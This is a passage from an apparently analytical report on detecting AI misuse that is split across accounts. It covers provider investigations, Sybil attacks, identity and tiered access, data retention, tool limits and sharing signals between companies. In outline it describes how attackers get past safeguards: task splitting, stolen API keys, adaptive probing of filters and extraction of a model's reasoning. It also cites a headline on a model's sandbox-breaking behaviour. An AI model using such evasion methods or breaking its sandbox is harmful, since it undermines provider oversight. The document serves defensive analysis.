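Much of this detection happens after the model has answered. In 2024, Anthropic published an early method called Clio. A language model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar conversations and describes each group, so analysts can look for patterns without reading individual users' chats. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built groups transcripts in a similar way, but while requests are still coming in.

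The investigations in Anthropic's 2026 report started from more varied leads, including automated alerts. A tip from OpenAI about a banned user who had returned to its platform led Anthropic to a propaganda campaign in Kenya. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, alerted Anthropic to another in the Central African Republic. Once investigators find one account, they look for others with the same infrastructure or patterns of use. They then build automated detectors for those patterns in case the same people come back.

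Attackers often make this easier by reusing material. Anthropic found influence operations that loaded nearly identical instruction files into hundreds of sessions. Brown and colleagues' monitor depends on this kind of resemblance, and these cases suggest that real operations sometimes show a lot of it.

A blocked request can also lead investigators to other accounts. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange in which a user sought help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators still looked further because the work was meant for a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. This is consistent with prediction 5, about second stages that only per-request scores can trigger, because the classifier led investigators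 to the other accounts only after one request had looked suspicious.

Anthropic has also selected activity for review based on who the users are. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. This approach can find work that no content filter would flag, but investigators have to examine a lot of legitimate research to find it.

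All of these methods depend on stored records. The covert biology platform reached Claude partly through a service with zero data retention, which means the content of requests is not kept, so investigators had less to search. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator returned within days and began sending sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

The public record of these investigations is also one-sided. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or investigators found them. This collection can show how caught attackers behaved, but it omits attackers who escaped and innocent users whose accounts came under suspicion. Attackers who split a task among accounts that Anthropic never connected would be the least likely to appear in it.

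Evidence from outside the providers could fill part of this gap. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on investigations at organisations that had been attacked, which can uncover an operation even if nobody noticed it in a model's traffic. Logs like those Cisco Talos collected could give a rough estimate of recall if providers disclosed how many of the logged users they had already banned. The estimate would probably be too high, because attackers who leave their logs exposed are likely to be careless in other ways too.

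## Linking accounts and restricting access: what it adds and what it costs

When attackers and ordinary users send the same requests, a provider needs information beyond the requests themselves. Sun and colleagues conclude that this information could come from reliable links between identities or from a cost for creating new ones. Control over what users do with the answers would also help. Providers already use versions of all three, and honest users bear much of the burden.

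### Why fake identities are cheap

In a Sybil attack, a single person poses as many. *The Sybil Attack*, by Douceur (2002), analysed the problem for peer-to-peer networks, which have no central operator. These networks protect data by spreading copies or fragments over several members' computers, but this gives no protection if those members are all the same person.

If no authority vouches for identities, two members of a network can prove directly that they are different only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For example, the network might give every newcomer a computing puzzle to solve within a minute. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest member the network wants to admit can still present ρ identities, rounded down. If an old laptop can pass the test, a machine fifty times as powerful can present fifty identities. Douceur also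 proved that the number of identities is unlimited unless everyone takes the test at the same time, because the attacker can finish one puzzle and use the same machine for the next.

Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't close these gaps. If q vouchers are enough to admit a new member, an attacker who controls q identities can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that a large system without a trusted authority could prevent the attack only under unrealistic conditions.

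An AI provider is in a better position because it decides who gets an account and can rely on outside authorities such as governments and banks. But each check is only as strong as the authority behind it. A passport is good evidence of identity because a government has tried to verify who holds it, while an email address proves very little. Douceur also warned that systems often depend on such authorities implicitly and can therefore be weakened by an apparently unrelated change.

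### Identity and payment checks

A subscription fee is also a test of resources, and a stronger one than a puzzle because the attacker doesn't get the money back. At a hypothetical $20 a month per account, a campaign with 5,000 accounts would cost $100,000 a month, which a company copying a rival's model might easily afford. A harmful task split into four parts would need at most four accounts, which would cost $80. Fees therefore deter spam and other low-value mass abuse much more than they deter a small split task. Payment details may help more than the fee if they show that several accounts have the same payer.

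OpenAI went further in April 2025, when it announced that organisations would have to verify their identity before using its latest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected developers to need a government photo ID from a permitted country and proof that they belonged to the organisation. Forrester thought one purpose was to tie each developer to a single organisation. This would make it harder for one person to appear as several unrelated customers.

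The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's method verified organisations, not individual users, and thought that preventing misuse would also require profiling users. An identity check shows who opened an account, but other people may be using it or collecting its answers. The activist who attacked political parties used stolen API keys, so every request appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Accounts that resell access have the same problem.

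Identity checks also exclude people. The World Bank has estimated that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and others have documents from countries that a provider doesn't accept. Some people who could pass a check, such as journalists protecting a source, have good reasons to stay anonymous. The provider or its contractor also has to handle identity documents, which are valuable to thieves. Providers limit these problems by reserving the strictest checks for their most sensitive capabilities, but this leaves most accounts with weaker links to a real person.

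### Limits on new accounts

A provider can also restrict accounts it has no history with. Recognising regular users made the most favourable case that Sun and colleagues analysed easy to defend, but only if attackers could not keep trying. In one of their experiments, an automated attacker that learned from which requests the service allowed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one with a fixed approach. Limiting how often new accounts can try would therefore help by reducing both an attacker's attempts and what the attacker could learn from them.

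Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a narrower restriction aimed at distillers, companies that copy models through thousands of fake accounts. New API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the transcript of Claude's reasoning, which had let distillers extract that reasoning. Existing accounts keep the feature for now, but Anthropic plans to remove it for everyone with future models and acknowledges this will affect a few customers' software. The change blocks one known technique, but it doesn't require new users to establish trust before they can request the parts of a split task.

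A probation period for all new accounts would inconvenience every honest newcomer. Completing it would also be weak evidence of honesty, because an attacker can wait it out too.

### How banks deal with split deposits

Banks have dealt with a similar form of splitting for decades. US rules require them to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone who wants to avoid a report can make several smaller deposits instead, which is known as structuring. If a bank knows that several cash deposits on the same business day are by or for the same person, it must treat them as one transaction, so three deposits of $4,000 at different branches count as one of $12,000. Structuring has also been a crime since 1986, even if the money was obtained legally.

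Aggregation works only because banks have to identify their customers. Even then, each bank can add up only the deposits it receives. Money is also easier to add up than requests, because any $4,000 can be added to any other, while an AI provider has to know which answers combine into something harmful. This is why Magnet needs experts to list the components of each attack. No law could sensibly ban people from asking two ordinary questions in separate sessions.

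Despite these advantages, banks raise many false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for a 2018 report. In one year, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or 4% of the alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. If that share held at every bank, about one alert in 600 would have led to a follow-up. These figures cover all kinds of suspicious activity, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The institute also has an interest in lighter rules. But even if investigators used ten times as many reports as these figures suggest, more than 98% of alerts would have produced nothing they used.

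Enforcement against structuring has also harmed people who had done nothing else wrong. In 2017 a US Treasury inspector general reviewed investigations in which the tax authority had seized money over suspected structuring, and found that the money had been obtained legally in about nine cases out of ten. Some business owners had kept their deposits small for ordinary reasons, such as insurance that covered no more than $10,000 in cash. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

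Banks can tolerate so many alerts partly because a report does not stop the deposit, and investigators can trace the money later. If an AI provider only files a report, the user still gets the answer, so the provider has to choose between blocking on weak evidence and investigating when it may be too late to prevent harm.

### Different access for different users

Providers can avoid part of this choice by giving verified users more access than everyone else. Anthropic's two most capable public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

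*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and high-risk security work, including penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. An older model answers blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

Biologists apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Security professionals use Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers.

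| Tier | Who can apply | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Login that resists phishing, and no API keys, from 15 December 2026 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Stricter requirements than for Defense Access |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | In-depth review with the US government, and no use through other companies' apps |

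Applicants verify their identity, describe their work and attest that they have the required security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. By default it keeps members' data to monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access later.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. It launched in February 2026 with automated identity checks and then added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals have to pass a government ID check. Since 1 September they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, and those without one return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The programme is now called Daybreak Access, and two of its tiers are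 called Blue and Red.

Verified accounts are worth stealing, and the login rules should make it harder for outsiders to take them over. However, the rules don't stop verified members from misusing their own accounts.

Tiered access can reduce how many matched benign requests a provider has to block, because the provider can allow a sensitive request from verified users and block the same request from everyone else. In Sun and colleagues' unfavourable case, suppose that 90% of the benign requests for every step came from verified users, that no attacker could get verified, and that everyone tried once. Full protection would then require blocking about 1.75% of matched benign requests instead of 17.54%. To meet the researchers' 1% limit, a little over 94% of the benign requests would have to come from verified users.

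Verification could work this well for advanced exploit development, which relatively few people do. It is unlikely to work for common software components, because a provider can't ask every programmer to join a security programme. The tiers also affect only requests the filter recognises as sensitive. An ordinary-looking part of a split task gets through on an unverified account, so the tiers protect mainly by making the attacker find another way to do the parts the filter recognises.

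### The burden on legitimate researchers

When Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 in July 2026, it acknowledged that a new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Claude Code users could later expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1, partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 reduced cybersecurity blocks by roughly another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If both cybersecurity reductions applied to the same traffic, about a sixth of the original cybersecurity blocks would remain.

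Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. For Fable 5.1, it supported a similar claim with external tests that found no critical jailbreak. But a filter can resist jailbreaks and still allow the harmless-looking parts of a split task, so these tests provide little evidence of whether the reductions made splitting easier.

The remaining restrictions have a small effect on most work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the difference to Fable's safeguards. The gap between the previous versions was larger on a coding benchmark, at 55.8% and 60.9%. These averages don't show the effect on people whose whole job falls within a restricted subject. Fable's biology filter still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology after Anthropic relaxed it in August (Constantin,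 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Verification doesn't help all of these people. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can get only Defense Access, although some of them do the same kind of testing as a company's red team. Anthropic also considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they mean an honest applicant can fail for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

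A blog post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme to banks' checks on high-risk customers. It objects to requiring extra review for offensive security work instead of treating it as normal use, and questions whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from lawsuits.

Restricted access can also put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. In Project Glasswing, an earlier programme, Anthropic gave selected organisations a Mythos model to secure their software, but limited how they could share their findings. Representative Josh Gottheimer objected that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic changed the rules so that members could share important information outside the programme.

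Anthropic replies more broadly that it wants to extend these capabilities to defenders as widely as it responsibly can. Its generally available models still review code for security, fix known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in a user's own source code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security work, which help researchers who lack money but not those who fail verification.

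### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

A provider can't connect requests that it has already deleted, but many businesses buy AI services with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that zero retention is incompatible with detecting sophisticated misuse, which can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 for this reason.

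CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that privacy rules prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models. Forrester said customers might also worry that the government could see records kept for safety monitoring, because the retention period coincided with a US framework for giving the government early access to new models. Anthropic replied that it does not train on business customers' data without permission, and that it deletes the data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

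Anthropic's compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud storage, optionally under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring analyses a rolling window of those records for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and alerts the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in late November. Two weeks earlier, *Fable 5.2 billiger, Claude Data kommt ungefragt* (Cornelißen, 2026) had reported that Anthropic's documentation still required 30-day retention for both 5.2 models unless Anthropic allowed an exception.

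OpenAI's Private Safety Processing system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, but not the prompts or responses, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August.

Both designs should help when an employee or a thief spreads a task over many sessions within one company. They are less suited to a task spread over several customers, because somebody would have to compare records that the customers keep separately. OpenAI might be able to compare the signals it receives, but a narrow signal contains much less evidence than a transcript. Anthropic's alerts go to the customer, which makes sense for a bank whose API key was stolen but is useless if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection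 or false alarm rates, so we don't know how many attacks are missed because of this compromise.

### Limits on tools and answers

When a model works as an agent, a provider can also restrict what the agent does, for example by letting it test only systems that the user has proved they own. Many of the attackers in Cisco Talos's logs claimed to have permission, and this rule would have stopped an agent from acting on a false claim, no matter how the user divided the work. The rule resembles Minerva's protection of files because every part of the attack has to pass through something the defender controls.

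Companies can already use a feature that lets their security teams inspect every prompt and tool call before Claude processes it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*). Anthropic designed the feature mainly to stop leaks of confidential data. A company could also use it to look for misuse, but a customer who intends harm would have no reason to switch it on.

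The Cyber Verification Program also limits access to the model by verified companies' customers. A verified company can apply to do security work for its customers, who receive finished results such as a report or repaired code. They never write prompts or see the model's raw output, so they can't collect the components of a harmful task by choosing the questions. The drawback is that verified companies cannot yet sell products built on this access, such as a scanner that customers run themselves, because Anthropic is not reviewing applications for them.

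Sun and colleagues' impossibility argument does not cover evidence from trusted tools, because that evidence adds information the requests lack. But limits on the agent's tools stop working once the user leaves the controlled environment, for example when the model only writes code and the user runs it at home.

### Sharing signals between companies

When someone divides a task among several providers, each has only part of the evidence. US law allows banks to share information about suspected money laundering with one another, and in 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Information about a particular user can help as well, as it did when OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to a propaganda campaign in Kenya.

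Such a tip works best after one company has identified an attacker. To detect a split task from its parts, companies would have to compare requests that look harmless, which means sharing information about many innocent customers. They could exchange coded versions of payment details or identity documents instead of names, but the codes would match only if the attacker used the same details with both companies.

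A shared blacklist would also spread mistakes. If companies automatically shared flags as unreliable as those from Brown and colleagues' user-level detector, then for each attacker, at least four innocent people could lose access to several services. A person wrongly flagged by one company could no longer turn to another, so adding someone to a shared list would need stronger evidence than temporarily blocking them at one company, and people on the list would need a way to appeal.

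### Requests that go elsewhere

These measures work only on services that adopt them. A user who fails an identity check can turn to a less careful provider, as the operator of the covert biology platform did after Anthropic banned its accounts. The user can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where there is no account to link and nobody else has a record of the requests. The developer can't withdraw a copy already downloaded.

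A provider gains less from restricting access if attackers can use an open-weight model instead. In Brown and colleagues' hacking exercises, for example, verifying every user of the guarded model would hardly have hindered an attacker who could run the open-weight model GLM-5.

Restricting access helps most when a guarded model can do something that no freely available model can. An attacker then has to send at least that part of the task to a provider, although the provider may never see the other parts. If open models catch up within months, as SecureBio's estimate suggests, verification only delays the attack. In cybersecurity, a delay is still useful if defenders get the stronger model first and use the time to fix their software. It is less useful in biology, where a few months may be too short to develop a vaccine or improve how DNA orders are screened.
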